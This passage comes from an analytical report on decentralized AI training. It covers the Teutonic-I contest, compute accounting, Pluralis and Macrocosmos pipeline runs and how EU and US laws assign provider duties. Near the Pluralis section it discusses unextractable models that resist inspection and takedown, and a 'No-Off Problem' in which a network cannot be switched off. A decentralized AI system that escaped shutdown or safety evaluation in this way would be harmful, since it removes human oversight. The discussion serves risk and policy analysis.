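| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 39.40 | 0.00 | 20.80 |
| Average of all 11 tests | 62.28 | 43.32 | 57.55 |

Teutonic-I outscored Covenant-72B on ten of the eleven tests with about an eighth of the parameters. Dendrite Holdings does not give the test settings, so others can't exactly repeat the comparison. The scores it reports for Covenant-72B match Covenant AI's own wherever both published one, so Dendrite Holdings may have copied them rather than testing both models under the same conditions.

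The model card acknowledges that it doesn't name the 12 datasets in the evaluation pool or give their licenses, proportions or filtering. It documents no safety training and warns that the model may produce false, biased or harmful text. The files that convert text into tokens are also missing, so users must get them elsewhere to run the model.

There is also no analysis of contamination, meaning the presence of test questions in the training data. Contributors earned money for predicting text rather than for test scores, so they had less reason to cheat on tests. But they chose their own training data, which could have included test questions by accident or design. *Quasar-230K*, an audit record for another model in the Quasar series, discloses that the model was trained on the questions and answers of the ARC-Easy test.

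### Why nobody knows the total compute

Nobody has recorded how much computation went into Teutonic's models. The organizers did not prescribe the data, hardware or training time, and the evaluator received only the finished models. Covenant AI could at least estimate its training compute from a standard workload.

Even with complete records, there would be several totals to choose from. Suppose the starting model took 500 units of compute:

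- Contributor A trains it with 4 more units and becomes king.
- B and C both start from A's model. B spends 6 units and loses, while C spends 5 and wins.
- D starts from C's model, spends 10 units and loses.

The organizers then publish C's model. Its compute could be any of these:

| What counts | Calculation | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Training by the winners | 4 + 5 | 9 |
| Training of all challengers | 4 + 6 + 5 + 10 | 25 |
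| Training by the winners, plus the starting model | 4 + 5 + 500 | 509 |

The last figure best describes what went into the published weights, while the second describes how much compute the contest attracted. If every challenger in the real contest had used the same amount of compute, all of them together would have used about 11 times as much as the line of winners leading to king 191. That total would still leave out models that contributors trained but never submitted, and the compute other AI models used to write any training text for them. The categories can also overlap, since a contributor who loses can train the same model further and win with it later.

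Each winner had to finish before the next could build on its model, so the winning line had only the 60 days from June 2 to August 1. Judging by the standard workload, a Covenant-72B contributor with eight B200 chips achieved about 4.3 × 10^15 operations per second. As a rough guide to scale, one such server running for all 60 days would have added about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP to the winning line, roughly a third of INTELLECT-1's total. Some winners may have used far larger clusters, and others much less compute.

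INTELLECT-1's MMLU score was only half of Teutonic-I's. So unless the winners had far more hardware than this, most of Teutonic-I's ability probably came from the model the contest started with. Dendrite Holdings doesn't identify that model, but the evidence points to Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B:

- SILX AI's *Quasar 10B* explains that the company built its model by starting from Qwen3.5-9B's weights, replacing some of the layers and training on about 30 billion more tokens.
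- Teutonic-I has the same number of layers, the same width and the same vocabulary size that Mirai, which offers a compressed version of Qwen3.5-9B, lists for the Qwen model.
- CortexLM's *Teutonic-1-Chat-Preview*, a chat model in the Teutonic series, describes a Qwen3.5 lineage and asks users to respect Qwen's terms.

If the contest did start from Quasar 10B, contributors raised its MMLU score by 26 points. Part of this gain may have been recovered knowledge that the original Qwen model had lost when SILX AI replaced its layers. CortexLM's chat model still scored slightly below Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (69.8% against 73.2%), but well above it on MATH-500 (88.6% against 68.2%). CortexLM's own training contributed to these results, so we can't tell from them how much the contest alone achieved.

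Inherited compute could easily exceed what the contest added. If Alibaba had trained its 9-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, for example, that alone would have taken 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the whole Covenant-72B run. Such earlier training can't be reliably determined from the finished weights. The Quasar-230K audit could not establish from the available evidence that the model it examined had been trained from scratch.

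The compute total also keeps growing after publication. CortexLM put its model through more pretraining, practice conversations and reinforcement learning, but did not publish how much compute this used. Bittensor Subnet 47 plans to start its own pretraining project from a Teutonic model. Each law's rules for modified models determine how much of this added compute counts toward its threshold.

### Who is still visible

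Most contributors are known only by a username or a blockchain address. ranupthestairs's *teutonic-5gb7e4b4-v4* (2026), which appears to be a challenger from June, consists of 16 gigabytes of public files with no account of the data or hardware used to make them. ryan's *teutonic-5dh8ebcycq-v271* (2026), from July, has no description either.

The organizers are easier to identify. Dendrite Holdings' model card credits the technical report to Steeves, Krzysztof Warchoł, Hubert Korzeniewski and Antoni Bombała, and lists their institution as "Bittensor Subnet 3 (Teutonic)". Because a subnet is not a legal entity, this attribution identifies four people but no company.

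The Hugging Face account that published the weights, dendriteholdings, has a name that sounds like a company's, but the model card doesn't list who owns it or where it is registered. Bottlepick's *albedo-qwen3.6-35b-dpo100* indicates that the account also published the kings of another series, based on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B. CortexLM credits a "CortexLM / Dendrite training stack", which suggests that it works with whoever runs the account.

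Whoever ran the evaluator had the most power over the contest. That party is not named, though Steeves and his co-authors are the obvious people to ask. The organizers fixed the architecture, the text mixture used for scoring, and the size of improvement that counted. Contributors could train on anything, but they earned money only for improvements on that mixture, so changing it redirected everyone's work without the organizers having to give orders. The organizers therefore did much of what a run operator does, though they never chose the training data directly.

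They could also have ended the contest by switching off the evaluator. With no new kings, contributors would have lost their reason to train. But there was no shared training process to interrupt, and each contributor had a complete model they could have continued training alone.

### The trillion-parameter target

In April, Steeves promised much larger models. The TAO Daily quoted him as predicting a model with 1 billion parameters within a week and one with 30 billion within a month, and then saying, "We are going to train 1 Trillion." The plan was to increase the size tenfold at each step, from 1 billion to 10 billion, 100 billion and then a trillion. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported later that month that the largest run was about four weeks away.

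The sizes that followed were smaller and less orderly. The first contest, also called Teutonic-I, began on April 13 with a 0.9-billion-parameter model. It ended that month and was followed by a contest with 3.3 billion parameters, according to JM Crypto's *Everything Bittensor Shipped in 7 Days*. In early May, Steeves announced a 24-billion-parameter model that would run the same layers several times for each token, according to The TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer*. A contributor's uploads to Hugging Face under the name Teutonic-XXIV suggest that a contest for this model took place. But Teutonic also published a 4-billion-parameter starting model in May, and the summer contest used 8.6 billion parameters.

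The next step was Teutonic-II, with about 110 billion parameters. A copy of its model card, which greyAll had posted by late August as *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, describes an untrained starting model with random weights. A contest that began from this model would have no earlier training compute to count, which would remove one of the gaps in the accounting. Although Teutonic-II is much larger than Teutonic-I, training it on the same amount of text would take slightly less compute, because only about 7.3 billion of its parameters are active for any one token.

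As of early December 2026, Teutonic does not appear to have announced any results for this model or the start of a trillion-parameter run. The method makes such a run difficult because every contributor has to be able to train the whole model alone. At 16 bits per parameter, Teutonic-I takes up 17 gigabytes and Teutonic-II about 220. A trillion-parameter model would take up 2,000 gigabytes, and a contributor would have to upload all of it for every challenger. Training it would need several times that much memory, which few independent contributors could afford for a chance at winning one duel.

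## Orion-100B and Pluralis: splitting one model among contributors

Each Teutonic contributor trains a complete model, but the companies Macrocosmos and Pluralis Research split one model among many machines, each holding only a few layers. People with a single graphics card can then help train a model too large for any of them to run. The split also makes it possible to build a model that no contributor can copy, and Pluralis wants to charge for using such models.

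### Passing work down a chain

The method is called pipeline parallelism. A language model processes text in layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. A pipeline divides them into consecutive groups, called stages, and puts each stage on a different machine:

1. The first machine runs a passage of text through its layers and sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to the second.
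2. Each later machine does the same, until the last one predicts the next tokens and measures the error.
3. Gradients travel back along the chain, and each machine uses them to adjust its own layers.

The first machine can start on a new passage while the second works on the previous one, so all the machines stay busy. Several machines usually hold copies of the same stage, so if one drops out, the others can take over its work.

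Splitting a model into a pipeline requires constant communication. DiLoCo's participants can train for hundreds of steps before they exchange anything, but a machine in a pipeline must wait for its neighbor to send the next activations. In the 8.6-billion-parameter model that Avraham and colleagues describe, a passage of 4,096 tokens produces 5,120 numbers per token at each boundary between stages, a total of 671 megabits. Sending them at 200 megabits per second would take 3.4 seconds, while a typical machine in the middle of the pipeline computes for about 0.3 seconds.

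Ordinary compression doesn't solve this, because each stage passes its errors on to the next and they can grow along the way. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, found that models failed to train properly when standard methods shrank the activations 100-fold. Their alternative is to restrict the model itself. Each layer adds its result to a running total, and Pluralis forces all these additions to lie along the same few directions, which every machine knows in advance. The sender subtracts the part that the receiver can look up for itself, and sends only the amount along each direction:

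sent = (activations − known part) × U

received = sent × Uᵀ + known part

U is the table of permitted directions. If the only one were (1, 2, 0, 1), a machine could send the number 3 in place of (3, 6, 0, 3). The 8.6-billion-parameter model used about 51 directions for its 5,120 numbers. The receiver recovers the activations exactly, so any loss comes from restricting the model, not from the transfer.

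Ramasinghe and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Protocol Model, Pluralis's name for a model trained this way. They spread 64 chips over four regions in North America, Europe and Asia, connected by links as slow as 60 megabits per second. Training was as fast as on 64 chips in one region, but 13 times slower without compression.

The method works better for larger models. Doubling the number of activations per token doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation, which leaves more time to send each message. For this reason, Epoch AI considers pipelines practical over slow connections. But adding stages also adds delays along the chain.

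### Orion-100B: a two-day test

In 2026 Macrocosmos used a pipeline to train a model with 100 billion parameters. Cruz believes it is the largest such run over the open internet (*Orion-100B*). The company split the model into 16 stages and ran three copies of each, using 48 Nvidia A100 chips in five US data centers. Its own compression method, ResBM, shrank each set of activations from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes.

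During the training phases, the chips averaged 30.8% of their theoretical top speed, which Cruz puts at about 65% of the speed of machines in one place with fast links. After about 100 minutes of training, the copies of each stage took another 22 minutes to synchronize, so the whole run may have been only slightly more than half as fast as those machines.

Orion had 100 billion parameters but was trained only briefly. Macrocosmos stopped the run after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. The run used roughly 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1% of INTELLECT-1's total and far too little to produce a useful model. At Orion's speed of 9,000 tokens per second, training on Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens would have taken almost four years. More copies of each stage would shorten this, but nobody has yet shown how well the system works with many more copies.

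Macrocosmos also rented all the chips, from several providers, so Orion was one company's multi-site training run rather than the work of an open collective. Cruz plans to admit untrusted contributors only after testing mixed hardware and cheap machines that providers can take back at short notice.

Macrocosmos has reason to be cautious. In June 2025 it opened its pipeline system, IOTA, to anyone, planning to train a 15-billion-parameter model in five stages. The system failed almost immediately under overload and deliberate attacks. The company switched to a 1.5-billion-parameter model and ran more than 700 experiments before scaling up again. Outsiders can already join Train at Home, a smaller public network that uses the same technology, but Cruz says the network needs more work before it could train a 100-billion-parameter model acceptably.

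### Pluralis's public runs

Pluralis has more experience training models on strangers' machines. Alexander Long founded the company, which raised $7.6 million from investors including CoinFund and Union Square Ventures, as Fortune (2025) reported. Its first public run, Node0-7.5B, used more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards, according to Pluralis. The table combines Cruz's figures for Orion with those in Pluralis' *What is Agora?* and, for Pluralis-8B, in Avraham and colleagues' paper. The FLOP totals are calculated from parameter and token counts, except for Pluralis-8B's, which the company measured.

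| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 |

Pluralis-8B used about half as much compute as INTELLECT-1. Contributors needed a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a 200-megabit connection, which a well-equipped hobbyist could have. The run had room for about 60 contributors' machines at a time. Requests to join came from 612 internet addresses, and 208 of them were admitted at least once. Over 40 days, 330 contributor machines took part, and the system kept running through 607 departures.

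For the same chip capacity, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional cluster. Its prediction error stayed slightly above that of a reference run on reliable machines, which covered a little under half as many steps. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison shows that unreliable machines did little harm but doesn't measure the effect of the compression. Pluralis-13B was a test of new networking software.

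Pluralis did part of the work itself. It alone ran the first and last of the seven stages, which together contained 12 of the model's 32 blocks of layers. It also kept four machines in each of the five middle stages. If those machines were as fast as its others, Pluralis supplied about 56% of the chip capacity and contributors supplied 44%.

Pluralis had machines in every stage and could have assembled the whole model. Contributors could not have done so even by pooling all five middle stages, because they would have lacked the beginning and end. Avraham and colleagues' statement that no single party ever possesses the full weights therefore describes the contributors' position better than the company's. Pluralis could also have expelled everyone else, because contributors' machines needed a digital pass that expired regularly and that only Pluralis could renew.

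### Making stolen pieces useless

Splitting a model does not by itself keep it secret. If a network let contributors hold any stage, someone could leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected them all. *Unextractable Protocol Models* proposes making pieces from different times incompatible. At regular intervals, one machine creates a random transformation and shares it with the next machine in the chain. The first builds the transformation into its layers and the second builds in the reverse, so the model's answers stay the same. Both machines then discard their record of the transformation.

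Suppose the first stage outputs 6 and the second multiplies it by 10, which gives 60. After one change, the first outputs 12 and the second multiplies by 5, and after another, the first outputs 60 and the second multiplies by 1, so the result is still 60. A thief who combines the oldest first stage with the newest second stage gets 6 instead. A single missing factor would be easy to guess, but in a real model the missing piece is a table of millions of numbers.

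The protection depends on several conditions:

- Most participants are honest, and no attacker controls more than a small share of the machines.
- The network assigns machines to stages at random, and makes anyone who rejoins wait until the pieces have changed twice.
- The network can check that contributors do their work correctly. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, acknowledged that no effective way to prove this existed for the largest models.
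- The training method tolerates the transformations. Pluralis tested the scheme with an optimizer called Muon, while Pluralis-8B used AdamW, which keeps additional records that the transformations would disturb.

For transformer models, the approximate chance that an attacker collects a matching set is:

chance ≈ (T − 2) × (3 × p × R)^S

where T is the number of changes, p the attacker's share of the machines, R the number of copies of each stage and S the number of stages. Take a model with 20 stages, ten copies of each and a million changes, which is almost a year at one every 30 seconds. An attacker with 5 of 1,000 machines would have a chance of about 1 in 30 billion. With 30 machines the approximation breaks down, and the exact formula makes success almost certain. Keeping each machine in one stage would lower the odds, but the example shows how much depends on the attacker's share being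 tiny. It also shows why the operator must not hold a large share itself, as Pluralis did in its 8B run.

A thief with mismatched pieces could also try to repair them by training them further. In tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, this took at least 60% of the compute needed to train from scratch. The scheme has been tested only in simulations on a single machine, not against real attackers or on an unreliable network.

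### Who could test, withdraw or sell such a model

If the scheme worked as intended, powers that Pluralis had over its 8B model would pass to nobody or to groups of contributors:

| Action | Pluralis-8B | Proposed network |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the complete weights | Pluralis | Nobody |
| Test the model's answers | Pluralis | Anyone with access |
| Publish the weights | Pluralis | Nobody acting alone |
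| Stop all use | Pluralis, unless it had released copies | All holders of any one stage, acting together |
| Delete the model | Pluralis, with the same exception | The same holders, if no backup existed |
| Collect payment for use | Pluralis, if it charged | The network, on contributors' behalf |

The proposed network would make a model harder to inspect than one with open weights, but possibly easier to withdraw. Anyone with a copy of Covenant-72B can keep using it, whereas a model split into 20 stages stops working once every copy of any one stage is gone. If each stage were held by ten machines, for a total of 200, shutting down the ten that held one stage would disable the model. Those ten would be hard to find because the design hides which machine holds which stage.

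Pluralis-8B's contributors downloaded their stage of the model from copies that Pluralis kept in cloud storage. If a network relied on one company for such backups, that company would have the complete model and would be the obvious target for an order from a regulator or court. A network without backups would avoid this but could lose the model by accident.

The weights are kept secret so that contributors can be paid. In Long's proposal, contributors would earn credentials in proportion to the computing they supplied. Using the model would require a credential, and contributors could sell either the credential or the access it gave. If anyone could download the weights, a cheaper host would undercut the network and the credentials would be worthless. Long leaves the technical details to later work. It is still unsettled who would set prices, refund a customer or pay damages. Pluralis wants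 models "owned by the collective", but a collective needs some legal form before it can sign a contract.

### Pluralis's case and the objections

Pluralis argues that open-weight AI depends on companies giving away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Those companies will eventually want a return, and volunteers cannot replace them without a way to recover their own costs. Long adds that a shared model would prevent a few firms from controlling a technology everyone relies on, and that the public could see its data and training methods. Any change to the model would need the agreement of many participants, because nobody could take the weights away and remove the safeguards.

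This last argument assumes that participants would want safeguards. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, described the company's goal as an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" competitor to the big AI firms. If contributors earn more when the model accepts every request, shared governance could just as easily keep safeguards out. Such a model would also be open only in the sense that people could help train it, since they couldn't download it.

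*Unextractable Protocol Models* concedes that hiding the weights would prevent some safety evaluations and could help people run harmful services without fear of a takedown. It suggests that participants with different interests monitor the model together and publish the results. Outsiders could still test the model's answers, but they couldn't inspect its weights for hidden behavior.

Long considers the "No-Off Problem" the most serious long-term risk. A company can switch off its own servers, but contributors to a profitable network would have to give up income to stop it, and newcomers could replace those who left. If a dangerous model were still in training, outsiders could join and sabotage it with bad updates. This would no longer work once the network could reliably check contributions, and Long writes that physical measures, such as cutting communication lines, might then be the only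 option left.

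## Whom EU and US AI laws treat as the developer

The EU's AI Act probably already applies to Covenant-72B, and Covenant AI is the party most likely to have legal duties for the model. Three US states have laws on advanced AI, but their threshold is about 200 times Covenant-72B's training compute, so they don't cover any decentralized run completed so far. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for large companies, but some definitions are broad enough to include a group of strangers who train a model together.

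### The EU definition of a provider

The AI Act puts its duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under Article 3(3), a provider is "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that develops the model or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or for free.

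Most participants in a collective meet at most one of these conditions. Contributors help to develop the model but usually don't publish it, while a hosting site distributes a model it didn't develop. A run operator that publishes the weights meets both, even if other people's machines did all the training. In a comparable example from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (general-purpose AI models), company A is the provider if company B develops a model for it and A puts that model on the EU market.

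Under the Act, a model reaches the market only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Unpaid volunteers with nothing to sell could argue that this excludes them. That argument would be harder for Bittensor projects to make, because contributors earn tokens they can sell and the subnet's owner takes a share of the payout.

A developer can also avoid being the provider by clearly excluding the EU when it releases a model. If another company then builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company becomes the provider. Covenant-72B and Teutonic-I both use the Apache 2.0 license, which does not exclude the EU.

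### The two EU thresholds

The Act doesn't specify a minimum size for general-purpose models, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative threshold. A model normally counts if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video, as summarized in EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. However, a larger model that can only transcribe speech would not count, and a smaller one with broad abilities might.

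The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission uses them in enforcement, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A court could read the Act differently.

The second threshold is in Article 51 of the Act itself, under which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk if it considers the model dangerous enough.

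The runs described so far compare with these thresholds as follows:

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? | Share of the EU's 10^25 | Share of the US states' 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 3.1 × 10^22 | No | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | No | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Consilience (version tested) | 2.9 × 10^23 | Yes | 2.9% | 0.29% |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | Yes | 4.8% | 0.48% |
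| Teutonic-I | Unknown | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown |

Even if Nous had finished Consilience as planned, the model would have stayed below half of the systemic-risk threshold.

The EU AI Act counts all the compute that goes into a model, so a collective can't stay below a threshold by dividing the work. If 20 contributors each put 6 × 10^23 FLOP into the same model, the total is 1.2 × 10^25, and the presumption of systemic risk applies. The total also includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training text.

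Kryś and colleagues warn of "compute structuring", in which someone splits a training run among several cloud companies so that none of them notices its full size. This could hide the run's size from regulators, but it would not change the provider's legal position.

### Consortia and their coordinators

The part of the guidelines closest to decentralized training covers models that several parties develop together. The provider of such a model is typically the coordinator of the consortium or collaboration, as the law firm Freshfields explains. It can also be the consortium itself, depending on the facts and contracts.

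This fits most of the earlier cases. Prime Intellect coordinated the INTELLECT runs, Nous planned Consilience, and Covenant AI designed and managed Covenant-72B. On Psyche, the "coordinator" is a program on a blockchain, which can't be a provider because it is neither a person nor a body. The Commission would have to look for whoever set up the run and released the model, which points to Nous.

The alternative, treating the consortium itself as the provider, would be more useful if nobody clearly coordinated the work, but it would be harder to enforce. The Commission would have to show that the participants formed a consortium, then find someone who could respond on behalf of the others. The phrase "other body" may be broad enough to include a group without a legal form, but the Act doesn't define it.

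### Becoming a provider by changing a model

Many decentralized projects start from somebody else's model. Under the guidelines, a person who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rule of thumb for this is:

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used for the original model

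If training the original model took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, anyone who uses more than 2 × 10^23 FLOP to modify it normally becomes a provider. Their duties cover only the modification, so they would have to describe the data they added but not the original developer's data.

Modifiers often don't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it. In that case, they use a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if the model has no systemic risk, or a third of 10^25 FLOP if it does.

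The rule leaves a gap when many people modify a model in turn. Suppose ten contributors each add 30% to the total compute of the model they receive. The total grows almost 14-fold, since 1.3^10 is about 13.8, but nobody has added more than a third to the model they received. Unless the Commission treats the contributors as one consortium or finds a coordinator, a very different model could emerge without anyone becoming its provider. Teutonic's contest, which has had many successive winners, comes close to this example.

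### The open-source exemption

Providers of general-purpose models normally have four main duties:

- keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request
- give information to companies that build products on the model
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for owners who have opted out of data mining
- publish a summary of the content used for training

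A model under a free and open-source license is exempt from the first two, and its provider, if based outside the EU, doesn't need to appoint a representative there. To qualify, the license must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, so a research-only license would not be enough. The provider must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use.

The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. The Commission published a template for the summary on July 24, 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. LexBlog notes that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A collective that used more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model would therefore have to meet all the obligations, even if it gave the model away.

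A provider loses the exemption if it charges for the model or otherwise makes money from it, for example by selling technical support tied to it. The Act doesn't mention token rewards. On the most natural reading, they don't affect the exemption, because the network uses them to pay people for training the model, much like wages or a research grant, and doesn't charge users to download it.

But a successful model may attract buyers for the subnet's token, which would raise the value of the owner's 18% share. The Commission could argue that the owner makes money from the model this way. That argument would be weak for Covenant-72B, because anyone can use the model without the token. It would be much stronger if users needed tokens for access. Pluralis's proposed network would not qualify in any case, because it would keep the weights secret.

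Token rewards therefore make it harder for a project to deny that its activity is commercial and falls under the Act, though they probably don't disqualify it from the open-source exemption.

### Applying the rules to Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B generates text, took almost five times the indicated minimum compute to train, and is available for download in the EU. It is almost certainly a general-purpose model under the guidelines. The main uncertainty is who its provider is.

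| Candidate | Reason to treat it as the provider | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant AI | It chose the architecture, data and settings and released the model | It could claim that it only wrote the rules and that the network trained the model |
| Operator of the main validator, if somebody else | It decided which updates entered the model | It did not release the model under its own name |
| All contributors together | They supplied the computing, and a consortium can be a provider | They have no known membership, legal form or joint decision to publish |
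| Opentensor Foundation | It controlled the network that paid for the work | It made no known decisions about the model |
| Site that hosts the weights | It distributes the model | An upload leaves provider status with the developer |

Covenant AI's counterargument is weak. The Act covers anyone who has others develop a model, and under the guidelines the coordinator of a joint project is expected to be the provider. Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor doesn't obviously change this, since the company had already released the model.

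As provider, it would need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. It could write most of the summary easily because it chose the text assigned to contributors, but it has no record of any extra text they used.

The reported fine-tuning by Gradients, another subnet, would probably not make that team a provider. Covenant AI's own chat version took about 15 billion tokens and 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP to train. A similar effort by Gradients would use 1.4% of the original compute, far below the one-third threshold.

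### Applying the rules to Teutonic-I

Teutonic-I is a harder case because nobody knows how much compute went into it. If the contest began with a Qwen model, as the evidence suggests, the result depends on how much compute the contestants added.

If Alibaba used 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train the original, as assumed earlier for illustration, the limit is a third of that, or 1.8 × 10^23. One server with eight B200 chips would have added about 2.2 × 10^22 to the winning line over 60 days, so the winners would have needed roughly eight such servers running the whole time to pass the limit. If the original compute can't be estimated, the limit drops to 3.3 × 10^22, which one and a half servers would reach in the same period. Either number of servers is plausible for a contest with more than 2,000 entries.

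These sums assume that the winners' work counts as a single modification. The best argument for this is that the organizers had the model developed. They fixed the architecture, set the test and rewarded improvements, then released the result as a finished product with its own name. The organizers can still be the coordinator even though the contestants were free to choose their own methods.

Jacob Steeves and the three other people credited with the technical report are therefore the first candidates, but writing a report doesn't prove that they ran the evaluator or decided to publish the weights. The owner of the dendriteholdings account did publish the weights, but may have acted for somebody else. An investigator could probably settle both points by asking Hugging Face who controls the account.

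The contestant who trained the final winning version is less likely to be the provider, because that person made only the last of 191 changes and had no say in the release. Each earlier winner could equally claim to have only modified the model. Alibaba remains responsible for its own model, but not for what others made from it if their changes were significant. If the changes weren't significant, nobody is the provider of Teutonic-I as a new model, and nobody has to document the additions.

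If somebody qualifies as the provider, Teutonic-I appears not to comply with the Act, because the model card from Dendrite Holdings contains no summary of the training data. The organizers might be unable to produce an accurate one now, since they never required contestants to report what data they used. Teutonic-I came out a year too late to get the extension until August 2027, which applies only to models on the EU market before August 2, 2025.

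### What the EU can do, and what it has done

The Commission acts through its AI Office, which gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can request documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a provider to reduce risks, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a collective with no turnover, the maximum would be €15 million. In September, a spokesman said the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

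In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but kept the August date for general-purpose models. The package also gave the AI Office sole authority over AI systems that a provider builds on its own model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For example, if Covenant AI offered a chat service in the EU based on Covenant-72B, the AI Office would supervise both the service and the model.

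The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received them. One set of questions covered the safety of the most advanced models, and another covered copyright and transparency, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). The second set went especially to providers that had skipped voluntary talks with the office or had not published a training summary.

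Teutonic-I lacks a summary, so its organizers are the sort of provider the second set of requests was meant for. There is no public sign that they or anyone else behind a decentralized training run received a request, though a recipient could have kept it private. The publicized cases involve large companies. In November, for example, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

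Limited staff may be one reason. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding by the organization Pour Demain that the office's planned staffing looks inadequate, and a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Such an office has good reason to start with companies that have known addresses and hundreds of millions of users.

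Outsiders can draw the office's attention to smaller projects. 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that anyone may file a complaint, and that whistleblowers and companies that build on a model have their own separate channels. A writer who suspects that a collective trained on pirated books could complain without knowing who the provider is, though the office would eventually have to find out.

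### How three US states define a developer

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on what they call frontier models: the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025); New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026); and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
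|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Frontier developer | "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" | Same | "a person who trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model" |
| Person | Not defined in the law | Includes any "group of persons acting in concert" | Same as New York |
| Large frontier developer | Annual revenue above $500 million, with affiliates | Same | Same |
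| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027; safety frameworks and audits in January 2028 |

The words "initiated the training" matter for collectives because a run operator can be a developer without owning any chips, since it starts the run and sets the goal. Covenant AI would easily fit this description if its model were large enough.

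Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three sets of threshold definitions "materially identical". This is true of the figures and of how the laws would apply to a normal company, but two differences could matter for a collective.

The first concerns whose compute counts. In California and New York, the developer must be a person who "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations. The better reading is that an operator used its contributors' machines to train its model, much as a company uses rented servers, but the wording leaves room to argue that the contributors used the compute. Illinois avoids the problem because its test is only whether the model's training used that much compute. The phrase "intends to use" does, however, let California and New York treat an operator as a developer while a run is still under way.

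The second difference is how the laws define "person". New York and Illinois list companies and associations, then add groups "acting in concert", a phrase neither law defines. Covenant-72B's contributors would probably fit, because they knowingly worked on the same model, kept to the same schedule and exchanged updates every round. The definition doesn't require them to know each other's names. Concerted action is harder to show for Teutonic's contestants, who competed against each other. But they accepted common rules and built on each other's work, so a court could decide either way.

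SB 53, California's AI law, does not say whether it covers groups of people acting together. California's political campaign law has covered any "organization or group of persons acting in concert" for decades, as Justia's *CA Govt Code § 82047* (2025) records. A collective's lawyer could argue that the legislature knew how to include such groups and chose not to in SB 53. The state could answer that SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally. The dispute may not matter much in practice, because California could pursue the company or individual who started the training run.

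The California, New York and Illinois laws all count the original training along with later modifications, so a slightly modified version of another developer's frontier model can itself be a frontier model. But in California and New York, the person who made the small changes probably isn't a frontier developer, because they haven't personally used 10^26 operations. The Illinois wording is less clear. None of the three laws has an equivalent of the EU's one-third rule.

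A large collective would rarely be excluded because of where it operates. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A permissionless run could meet this condition if just one contributor ran a server there. The law exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research on AI, but not a wider collective that one of them joins.

### Why a collective would escape most US duties

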